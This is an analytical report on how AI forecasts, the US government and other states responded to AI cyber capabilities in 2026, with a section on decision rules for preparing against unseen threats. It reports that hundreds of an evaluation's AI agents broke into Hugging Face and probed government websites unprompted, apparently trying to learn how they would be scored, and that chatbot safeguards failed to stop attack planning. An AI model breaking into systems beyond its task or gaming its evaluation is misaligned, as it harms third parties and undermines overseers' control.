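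Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also had to revise his forecasts. According to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he thought METR's time horizons would double about every 170 days and saw no particular reason to expect much faster progress over the next two years. He had predicted that AI would speed up research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

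Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, published a widely read forecast in the early 2020s whose central estimate for human-level AI was the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, though generally admiring, concludes that this date no longer seems plausible. In November 2026 Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her and Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very many people or the government would be overthrown. On 19 November the American defence news site Defense One put the admission of error in a headline, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026).

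Most of these people were responding to the same report, so their many revisions in one month are weaker confirmation than they appear. If METR's estimate is wrong, the revisions based on it are wrong too. The forecasters also know one another well, and Mother Jones notes that Cotra and Christiano are married.

### How far one report should move a forecast

Some of the change in dates follows from arithmetic, so a large jump is not by itself a sign of panic. If a milestone is three and a half years away at the old pace, it is about 22 months away at 1.9 times that pace. In November 2026, a forecaster who had expected the milestone in spring 2030 would move the date to autumn 2028 without assuming any further acceleration.

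The result depends heavily on the 1.9 figure. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the test questions were. At 1.1 the milestone would move forward by only about four months, while at 2.9 it would arrive around the beginning of 2028.

Lifland and colleagues checked the new date in several ways. They extended the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing promising ideas, and got July or September 2027. Extending researchers' reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. They also kept only the simulated futures from their existing model in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Half of those futures had a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027.

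This last method keeps only the unusual futures in which almost everything favoured fast progress, because such a speed-up was very unlikely under the model. If the model is missing something, such as another cause of the speed-up, selecting those futures will not correct the omission, and the early date can hide this weakness. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, which fitted the evidence better, the expected date moved later.

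How much a report should change a forecast depends on how likely the report would be if the forecast were right, compared with if it were wrong. A forecaster might give a 25% chance to AI taking over AI research in 2027. If METR's findings had a 60% chance of appearing when that is going to happen and a 10% chance when it is not, the forecaster should move to 67%. If the second figure were 30%, because the index is noisy or the earlier growth was unusually slow, the forecaster should move only to 40%.

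Anthropic's redactions make that second percentage hard for outsiders to judge. METR's four researchers saw the withheld evidence during their 11 weeks at the company, so their conclusion deserves some weight. But they were unsure how to combine the evidence, much of which had more than one plausible explanation. Some of the evidence they published is also weak. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, staff with access to Anthropic's strongest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive.

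Zvi, who writes a widely read blog on AI, argues that people who made major changes to their forecasts in November had been mistaken beforehand. Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he asks what readers had expected METR to find. A forecaster's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold after the next report, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who gives an event a 25% chance, and is 90% sure that METR will report a large acceleration, can rise to no more than 28% when it does, and should have made any further increase earlier.

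This criticism is fair to anyone who believed Anthropic's figure and left their forecast unchanged. It is less fair to those who discounted the figure because the company gains from impressive claims, since confirmation by an outside group, METR, gave them new information, even though METR depended on Anthropic for access. Zvi thinks some people have now revised their forecasts too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while Lifland's group considers it likely.

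Forecasters who respond correctly to each piece of evidence will sometimes move their predicted dates later and then earlier, as the AI Futures Project did, so a change of direction is not evidence of a bad forecaster. A long run of changes in the same direction is more suspicious, because it suggests that the forecaster could have predicted the next one. Todd's repeated underestimates had this pattern until he corrected for the faster trend at the end of 2025. One reversal is not enough to show whether the AI Futures Project adjusts its forecasts by the right amount.

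The November revisions also assume that gains on easily checked tasks carry over to choosing what to study and recognising a mistaken result. Anthropic's index suggests that AI will soon replace researchers only if this is true, and the Active Site trial gives some reason to doubt it. Biologists made a comparable assumption about their virology test, and the trial, the only one so far, found much less practical benefit than most of them expected. The comparison is imperfect, because AI research is done on computers and does not depend on a novice's manual skill. Anthropic's staff are also experts who can recognise a wrong answer, which many of the trial's participants could not do.

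## How governments responded to AI threats in 2026

Governments had to decide what to do about models that companies had already built. Officials could draw on forecasts of what AI would soon be able to do, controlled tests of particular models and, from July, incidents in which AI agents broke into real computer systems. The US government took its most forceful step in June, before the first of those incidents became public.

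### Tests of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release. Anthropic (2026) claimed the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company shared the model with large technology firms and others through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers found the same flaws.

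The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, evaluated Claude Mythos Preview independently of its developer. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, about 20 hours of work for a person. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

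In May the institute tested a newer version. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it took over the same network in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second network, which the earlier version had failed to do, in three of ten. The samples are small, and if the two versions were equally good at the first network, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. But a small improvement could also double the success rate. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, the success rate at each step would only have to rise from about 96% to 98%.

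The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it network access, but that the tests did not show whether it could attack well-defended ones. The tests provided evidence that the capability works, but little about how much of the harm would get past defences.

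The institute's tests may also have understated the danger, because the model's results were still improving when it reached the limit on computing power. A real attacker could also keep trying after a failure, although defenders who noticed the early attempts could block later ones.

Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview’s cyber abilities* records a common objection to the alarm about Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks, and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique, but a weaker reason to think that either model was harmless, because GPT-5.5 had been available for only a short time.

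### Voluntary access to new models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. His administration had reportedly spent months weighing other aims against fears that advanced models would greatly accelerate cyberattacks, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cybersecurity abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence for new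 models. It also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, and told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that the White House had asked for up to 90 days of access in an earlier draft of the order. The law firm Pillsbury says the White House reportedly edited the order in response to industry concerns.

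The order has the government set a capability threshold, whereas developers set the earlier ones. The benchmark is secret, which makes it harder for developers to train a model to do well or badly on it but prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is in the right place. The threshold covers only cybersecurity, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not put a model over it. The reporters Sanger and Volz point out that the review leaves out open-source models, which anyone can adapt. Because the arrangement is voluntary, the government will learn most about the developers willing to cooperate, who may not be the ones it most needs to examine.

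### Eighteen days of restrictions

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model for general use with the same underlying abilities as its restricted model Mythos 5 but more safeguards. Three days later the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

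Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company said that a demonstration it had seen, and believed was the basis for the order, had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

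Outsiders had only Anthropic's account of that evidence, and the company had an obvious interest in playing it down. The government may also have known more than it could safely put in a letter. But the order applied to a model that Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people, and the classified benchmark that might have justified such a decision was not due until August.

More than 100 cybersecurity specialists asked the administration to lift the restriction. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* quotes their view that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They were objecting more to the restriction than to the claim of danger, because if several models can do the same thing, restricting one takes a tool away from defenders and leaves attackers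 with alternatives. Many of the signatories used such models in their own work, which gave them relevant knowledge and a stake in the outcome.

The restriction also affected people whose job was to assess the threat. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to Mythos, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. The NSA had reportedly lost access too, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports*.

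In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic promised to give federal authorities early access to future frontier models and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way of scoring weaknesses in safeguards.

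It is hard to tell from this sequence how much officials had revised their view of the danger. They may have decided that the models were safer than they had thought, or obtained the cooperation they wanted. The government and Anthropic were already in dispute. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had named Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic had also resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

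### A reported test on classified systems

At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, argued for mandatory tests of advanced AI models before release. He said that one model, Mythos, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, and attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command.

An unnamed official later gave the Associated Press a more limited account. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems, and Mythos had found some vulnerabilities within hours, but this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA declined to comment. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in The Economist, wrote that it was probably a mistake to take the words literally and that he should have added caveats. By then, Straight Arrow reports, people on social media had presented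 the quotation as confirmation that the NSA had been breached.

The two accounts imply very different levels of danger. Finding a flaw is one step in an attack, and an intruder may still have to exploit it, move through the network and avoid detection. The official's account is more specific, but it is anonymous and came from a government with reason to protect its reputation. Until someone publishes the results, the test is evidence that officials took the model seriously and found some weaknesses, but it does not establish how many systems the model could have entered.

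### A forecast measured in months

On 22 June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, on a timeline of months rather than years.

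Journalists disagreed about what the agencies expected to happen within those months. In *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, Regan took them to mean that AI able to overwhelm government and business defences was months away. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, took them to mean that hacking abilities like those of the restricted models would become widely available within the year. Regan's reading is about whether a capability will exist, while CyberScoop's is about how many people will have it, which affects the chance that someone uses it.

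The warning's sentence about months specifies no event or probability, so nobody can judge whether it was right. In December, a supporter could cite AI's progress since June, and a critic could cite the absence of a cyber catastrophe. The warning would have been a more useful forecast if it had given a test, a date and a probability, such as a 70% chance that an openly available model would complete the British institute's first network by the end of the year.

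The statement's advice was clearer. The agencies told organisations to replace old systems, repair faulty software, limit access to critical systems and use AI in their own defence. *The Cipher Brief*, a national security website, published an article by a former intelligence official who broadly supported the warning. The website also noted that outside experts did not consider the threat wholly new, and that the remedies were familiar. AI had mainly made attacks faster and allowed more people to carry them out. Such changes can still make a familiar threat more dangerous, because an organisation that takes three months to repair a flaw is much more exposed if attackers need a day to find it instead of a year.

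None of this advice was binding, and it was more useful to some organisations than others. Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney told Regan that large companies already invest in cybersecurity, but that small and medium-sized ones would be "sitting ducks".

### Incidents on real systems

In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation would score them.

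Nobody had told the agents to attack the company. The second factor in a threat estimate is the chance that someone uses a capability if it works, and analysts normally judge it by looking for an adversary with a motive. After July, they also had to include the chance that a system would use the capability without instructions. A single incident was not enough to estimate reliably how often such attacks would happen or how much harm they would do.

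OpenAI acted before any new law required it to. Axios reported in August that the company had paused some of its training for two weeks. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites, and the Associated Press reported that the company had paused training its latest models.

The government was slower to act, and in mid-September Sanger and Volz found almost no substantive response in Washington. At a cybersecurity conference that month, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration was balancing innovation with security, but he did not directly address the recent incidents. Some members of Congress proposed investigations, and House Democrats proposed creating a select committee on AI if they won the chamber. No existing committee had clear responsibility for AI, because it affects employment and the military as well as technology.

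The June order had told prosecutors to pursue people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully. This is a better fit for a criminal who directs an agent than for a developer whose agents break in during a test without anyone intending it.

### Calls to slow down, and the president's answer

The July breach was one of several events that led to calls to slow AI development. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the industry to slow down and the government to step in. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of claiming to be concerned while racing to build superhuman systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the risk of mass extinction over the next decade above 10%.

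On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a global slowdown. Elon Musk agreed, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expressed support. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a warning that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they were, and that researchers would have to change course.

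Two days before Amodei's essay appeared, a reporter asked Trump whether he was concerned about AI causing human extinction. Trump said no, and that he was worried about the "very bad position" the country would be in if it did not win at AI. He added that the United States was leading China "by a pretty good period". In November he called superintelligence (SI, the administration's preferred term for AI) "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He opposed "globalist regulation" and any rule that would destroy the technology's potential.

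The president and the executives were partly arguing about different proposals. Amodei wanted a global slowdown, while Trump warned of what would happen if the United States fell behind. The United States would keep its lead in a global slowdown unless China secretly ignored it. The disagreement therefore depends on whether each government could check what the other was doing, as well as on how dangerous AI is.

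The case for a pause also depends on the size of the American lead. In June Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said that China was months or even weeks from matching American AI. A three-month pause would cut a nine-month lead to six months but erase a six-week lead. A short pause therefore looks less risky on Trump's view that the lead is long than on Garbarino's estimate.

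### The accord of six companies

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. In October, he announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate government efforts to keep America ahead in AI.

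The accord gained deadlines on 3 December, when members of the task force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House announced that each company would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for keeping its models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways by 31 December. Minimum standards for these controls would be in place by 31 January 2027, and each company would "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

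The process for monitoring unexpected access addresses the kind of failure that occurred in July, so those incidents probably influenced the accord. Outsiders will be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor by the deadline, but they will find it harder to judge the quality of the audits because each company chooses and pays its own auditor.

In November, the Government Accountability Office, which carries out investigations for Congress, published a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The agency found that their safeguards did not stop federal investigators from developing detailed plans for terrorist attacks, according to Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*. The test is evidence about safeguards, but how much a chatbot would help a real attacker also depends on what that person could do without it.

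### Talks with China

In late September the United States and China agreed to hold what Washington called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments did not seem close to a joint safety policy. President Trump turned down calls to work with China on AI safety despite the progress at his summit with Xi Jinping, according to a 2 October headline in The Star (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

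The dialogue went ahead anyway. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China should have no illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The two countries would set up a direct channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as also expecting the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

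A warning channel is useful even to governments that do not trust each other. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network without being told to, Chinese officials could mistake the attack for a deliberate one. A quick message from the US government might prevent retaliation if the officials believed it.

Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi also agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement included the agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without defined limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Requiring human involvement may not give people much control if they have only ten seconds to approve a recommendation.

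### Whether leaders acted only on what they had seen

A common explanation for slow responses is that leaders act only on dangers they have already seen. The events of 2026 fit it poorly.

| Date | Main evidence | Government action | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Tests and company claims | Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary for developers |
| 12 June | Demonstration of a weakness in safeguards | Restriction on foreign nationals | Binding, withdrawn after 18 days |
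| 22 June | Forecast | Five Eyes warning | Advice |
| 29 September | Incidents, tests and public warnings | White House accord | Voluntary |
| November | The same, and rivalry with China | US-China dialogue | No published binding terms |

The binding measure came in June, in response to a demonstration, and the measures that followed the July incidents were voluntary. This order is evidence against the idea that leaders respond only to real attacks. However, it doesn't prove what caused each decision, and five measures, most from one administration, are a small sample.

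Counting a demonstration as something leaders have "seen" would preserve the explanation but make it very hard to refute, because almost any evidence other than a written estimate would then count too. There is some reason to count it, since watching a model find flaws is more vivid than reading a forecast, and the NSA had also tested Mythos itself. But a narrower version is easier to defend. Officials acted most forcefully when they had a specific weakness in a named product and a legal power they could use the same day, and the Five Eyes forecast gave them neither.

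The July breach may also have been too mild to test the explanation. It involved no reported deaths, and officials who had feared an AI catastrophe could begin to treat such breaches as ordinary cyber incidents, much as commentators came to see new missiles as normal after their first use. A larger incident might have led to binding laws.

### Reasons other than misjudgement

A government can respond weakly to a danger it has estimated correctly. Trump gave competition with China as his reason, which doesn't require him to think AI is harmless. An official could believe that unrestrained development carries a 5% risk of disaster and still prefer it to a pause, if they also believed that China would continue and the risk would be just as large but under someone else's control.

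Cost is another reason, and companies raised it with officials. Michael Garcia, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency, told Sanger and Volz that technology executives phoned the president about policies they disliked, and that those policies were then changed or dropped. The cut in early access from 90 days to 30 is consistent with this kind of pressure.

Trump also had an incentive to delay, as does any leader who will probably leave office before expensive precautions bring benefits. The incentive is not evidence that it caused the delay.

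The administration had also objected to regulation on principle before the incidents. At the start of the June order, it refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". On this view, rules do harm by slowing medical, commercial and military uses of AI, so even a leader who judged the danger accurately might choose voluntary measures. But the administration also imposed the June restriction, which was strict, so its objection to regulation does not explain everything it did.

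Some people doubted the companies' motives. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Coxon's warnings a media operation intended to frighten the public into accepting regulation. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, blamed the cybersecurity industry for stirring up fear. Alarm about a product can advertise it, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Huang had a financial interest too, because a slowdown in AI would reduce Nvidia's chip sales. Doubt about motives is also a poor reason to dismiss the British tests or the GAO's findings, because neither the British testers nor the GAO sells AI.

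These explanations predict different things, so later events could help distinguish them. If distrust of the companies is the main obstacle, independent test results should persuade officials more than an executive's essay does. If the main obstacle is competition with China, officials should become more willing to accept limits once they can verify that China is observing them. An administration opposed to regulation in general would reject limits even then.

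A weak response also does not prove that leaders underestimated the threat. Sanger and Volz compare the response with the "one percent doctrine" of Vice President Dick Cheney, who held after the September 2001 attacks that the government had to act on even a remote chance of catastrophe. Many computer scientists consider the current warnings exaggerated, and there is no record of past extinctions to check Hubinger's figure against. A government that acted on every 1% danger would also have to take far more action than it could manage, including actions with catastrophic risks of their own.

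### What public statements leave out

Less than two weeks before Xi's visit, Trump told a reporter that he had no concerns about extinction. He may believe that, but he may also have wanted to reassure investors or avoid seeming anxious before a negotiation. His remark in November that "we have to be careful" could reflect a higher estimate of the danger, a different audience or both.

Silence from other officials is equally hard to interpret. Former officials told Sanger and Volz that some people in the administration wanted to do more about AI safety but feared getting ahead of the president. If so, their public statements would understate their concern. Officials who want a larger role or budget for their agency, on the other hand, have reason to sound more worried than they are.

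Even an official assessment may reveal little about what officials expect. At the December meeting, the task force and the companies repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Officials could truthfully say this if they expected serious trouble in two years, or next month for only a few systems.

Classified assessments, the results of the NSA's benchmark and instructions to agencies would be better evidence of what leaders believed, but budget requests become public sooner and require officials to give something up. If the next budget funds replacing vulnerable government systems much faster than before, officials probably take the Five Eyes warning more seriously than the president's remarks suggest.

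## Methods for deciding before a threat has been seen

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*. AI systems improve within months, but evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, while one that waits for firm evidence may be unprepared when the danger arrives. Major laws usually take years to pass, so a government that waits may act much later than it intended.

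Leaders can have evidence of a threat before it has caused any harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm. But physicists could predict a bomb's effects from a well-tested theory, and the report accepts that AI evaluation still lacks a rigorous science. An official judging an AI system therefore needs a way to decide with weaker predictions.

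### A simple rule

Suppose preparing for a threat costs C. A government that waits pays nothing if the threat never strikes. If it does strike, the government suffers extra damage D because it was unprepared, and then pays C anyway to be ready for the next attack. Let p be the chance of a strike during the period the preparation would cover.

cost of preparing now = C

expected cost of waiting = p × (C + D)

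Preparing now is cheaper when:

p > C / (C + D)

If C is 1 and D is 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. A threat can therefore be very unlikely and still justify preparation. A government that prepares for threats just above this threshold will find about 19 times out of 20 that it did not need to, and critics can call each of those preparations a waste.

The rule requires officials to tell a 3% chance from a 7% chance, which is hard when they are overconfident, even after brief training of the kind Friedman tested.

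It also gives a reason not to drop threats from a list only because they are unlikely or distant. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. If a defence takes three years to build, a government that plans from such a list will start too late.

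### Where the rule fails

A government has to prepare for many imagined threats from the same budget. Suppose it faces 30 unrelated threats, each with a 6% chance of striking and the same costs as before. Under the rule, it should prepare for all 30, although on average fewer than two will strike. Preparing for all of them would cost 30 units, less than the expected 37.8 from waiting, but a government with only ten units to spend has to choose which threats to prepare for.

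One method is to rank threats by the expected cost that each unit of spending avoids, which is p × (C + D) / C. Each of the 30 threats scores 1.26. A threat with a 3% chance, a preparation cost C of 2 and a D of 100 scores 1.53, so it should come first even though it is half as likely. The ranking is still vulnerable to errors in the estimates, because analysts who assess hundreds of imagined threats will overrate some by chance, and those are the most likely to reach the top.

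D is also a guess, and the threshold is very sensitive to it. Preparation may prevent only part of the damage. If it prevents a share e of D, and the government does not have to pay for the preparation again after an attack, the threshold becomes C / (C + eD). The table shows both effects when C is 1.

| Extra damage if unprepared (D) | Threshold if preparation prevents all of it | Threshold if it prevents a quarter |
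|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 44% |
| 20 | 5% | 17% |
| 100 | 1% | 4% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Someone who wants a programme approved can get it approved by raising D, because a high figure is hard to disprove for a weapon that nobody has used. Such figures are uncertain even for a familiar harm like cybercrime. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion of damage worldwide each year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central estimate. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to set any numerical threshold.

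Preparation often fails because the threat differs from the one planners expected. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues note that planners did not anticipate people without symptoms spreading a virus, as happened with COVID-19.

A defence can also provoke or deter a rival, and that reaction can matter more than the quality of the defence. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance, C is 1, D is 20, and preparation would prevent half of D. The average loss is 2.0 with preparation and 2.1 with waiting, so preparing is slightly better. If the rival sees the preparation as a threat and the chance of attack rises to 15%, the average loss with preparation rises to 2.5 and waiting is better. If the defence deters the rival and the chance falls to 5%, the average loss with preparation is only 1.5.

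The rule assumes that preparation costs the same after the first strike as before it, which may be too optimistic. Bommasani and colleagues cite the early internet, which was designed for a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers had warned about computer security since at least the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student's program, which he had meant only to count the machines online, spread to 5% to 10% of them within a day. The weaknesses remained as the network grew, and they became much harder to remove. If preparing late costs five times as much, the threshold falls only from 5% to 4% when D is 20, but from 33% to 14% when D is 2. Rising costs are therefore a stronger argument for early action against moderate threats than against catastrophic ones.

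Sarma and colleagues set out the case against regulating AI early. Early rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hinder defensive uses of AI and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. They add that the argument from unequal costs, taken to its extreme, can justify almost any spending. They recommend starting with measures that would be useful under many assumptions, such as technical expertise within government and the ability to test AI systems.

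### Planning for many crises at once

In capability-based planning, planners imagine a wide range of crises, list what a government would need to be able to do in each, and favour abilities that help in many of them. American defence and homeland security planners have used it for years. Mengesha and colleagues adapted it to AI in three steps.

The researchers first built a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class they chose three yes-or-no features. For cyberattacks, these were whether someone intended the harm, whether few or many people had the capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval. They then looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations. They did this to keep the library from filling up with whatever people were worried about at the time. An American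 planning exercise of the 2000s had that problem, because 12 of its 15 scenarios were about terrorism.

They then listed 65 government capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as cutting off a deployed AI model. A rater answers three yes-or-no questions about each capability in each scenario. Does the scenario create a need for it? Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation? Would the response fail without it? The rater also scores how much it would help and how much it would harm others, each on a three-point scale.

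In the last step, a government chooses a rule for using the ratings to pick capabilities. It might pick those that help in the most scenarios without serious side effects, those that change the outcome of a crisis, or those that nothing else can replace in the worst cases. None of these rules requires estimating how likely a scenario is.

The researchers tried the method on only 13 of the 65 capabilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. If this result holds up, a government could begin with coordination before settling how likely or serious the threats are. One inexpensive measure would be to decide now which agency leads in each kind of crisis.

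This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most of the rules count any capability that helps at least partly. The one rule that counts only decisive help gave a different order, with mobilising institutions decisive in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32%. A capability described as broadly as mobilising institutions will also be relevant to almost any crisis.

The response to some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. A government with an independent 90% chance of having each capability would have only a 28% chance of having all 12, so closing one gap may achieve little while others remain. The raters also judged that governments could improvise more of the response to biological and cyber crises than to the other two classes.

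The researchers rated the capabilities themselves, with at most two ratings each, and present the results as an illustration. A full exercise would cover 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios, or 1,820 combinations, before adding more raters. The pilot showed that a small team can build such a table. It did not test whether different experts would agree on the ratings, or whether a government that used the method would handle a crisis better.

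Although the method leaves out probabilities, it still gives higher scores to capabilities suited to whichever kind of scenario is most common in the library. It also gives no guidance on when to buy an expensive capability that only a few scenarios need.

### Waiting for a trigger

A government can postpone expensive measures until it sees a trigger, an agreed sign that the danger is closer. AI developers use a version of this in "if-then commitments", under which a company applies stated safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold.

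Waiting for a good trigger can have a much lower expected cost than preparing now or waiting for an attack. Take a threat with a 10% chance, a C of 1 and a D of 20. Preparing now costs 1, and waiting for the attack costs 2.1 on average. Suppose the trigger has an 80% chance of giving enough warning to finish preparing if an attack is coming. Ignoring false alarms, the expected cost of waiting for the trigger is then 0.1 × (1 + 0.2 × 20), or 0.5. If the chance of enough warning is only 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.3 and preparing now is better. The two options have equal expected costs when the chance is 55%.

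To choose triggers, planners need conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume some other event has happened. Planners can then compare possible warning signs by how much each is likely to change an estimate. Suppose a forecaster puts a risk at 3%. One sign has a 20% chance of appearing, and the forecaster would raise the estimate to 7% if it appeared and lower it to 2% if it did not. The expected change is 1.6 percentage points. Another sign has a 50% chance of appearing but would change the estimate only to 3.2% or 2.8%. Its expected change is 0.2 points, which makes the first sign eight times as useful to watch.

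In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for informative signs of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, and produced 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts, which measured how informative each answer would be about that risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the average new question due to be settled in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

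That is a large effect, but only eight people judged it, and it measures how much they expected to change their minds, not whether their new estimates would be more accurate. The biorisk survey is a reason for caution, because AI passed the test that the survey's experts had treated as a warning sign, yet a later panel's median estimate of the risk was no higher.

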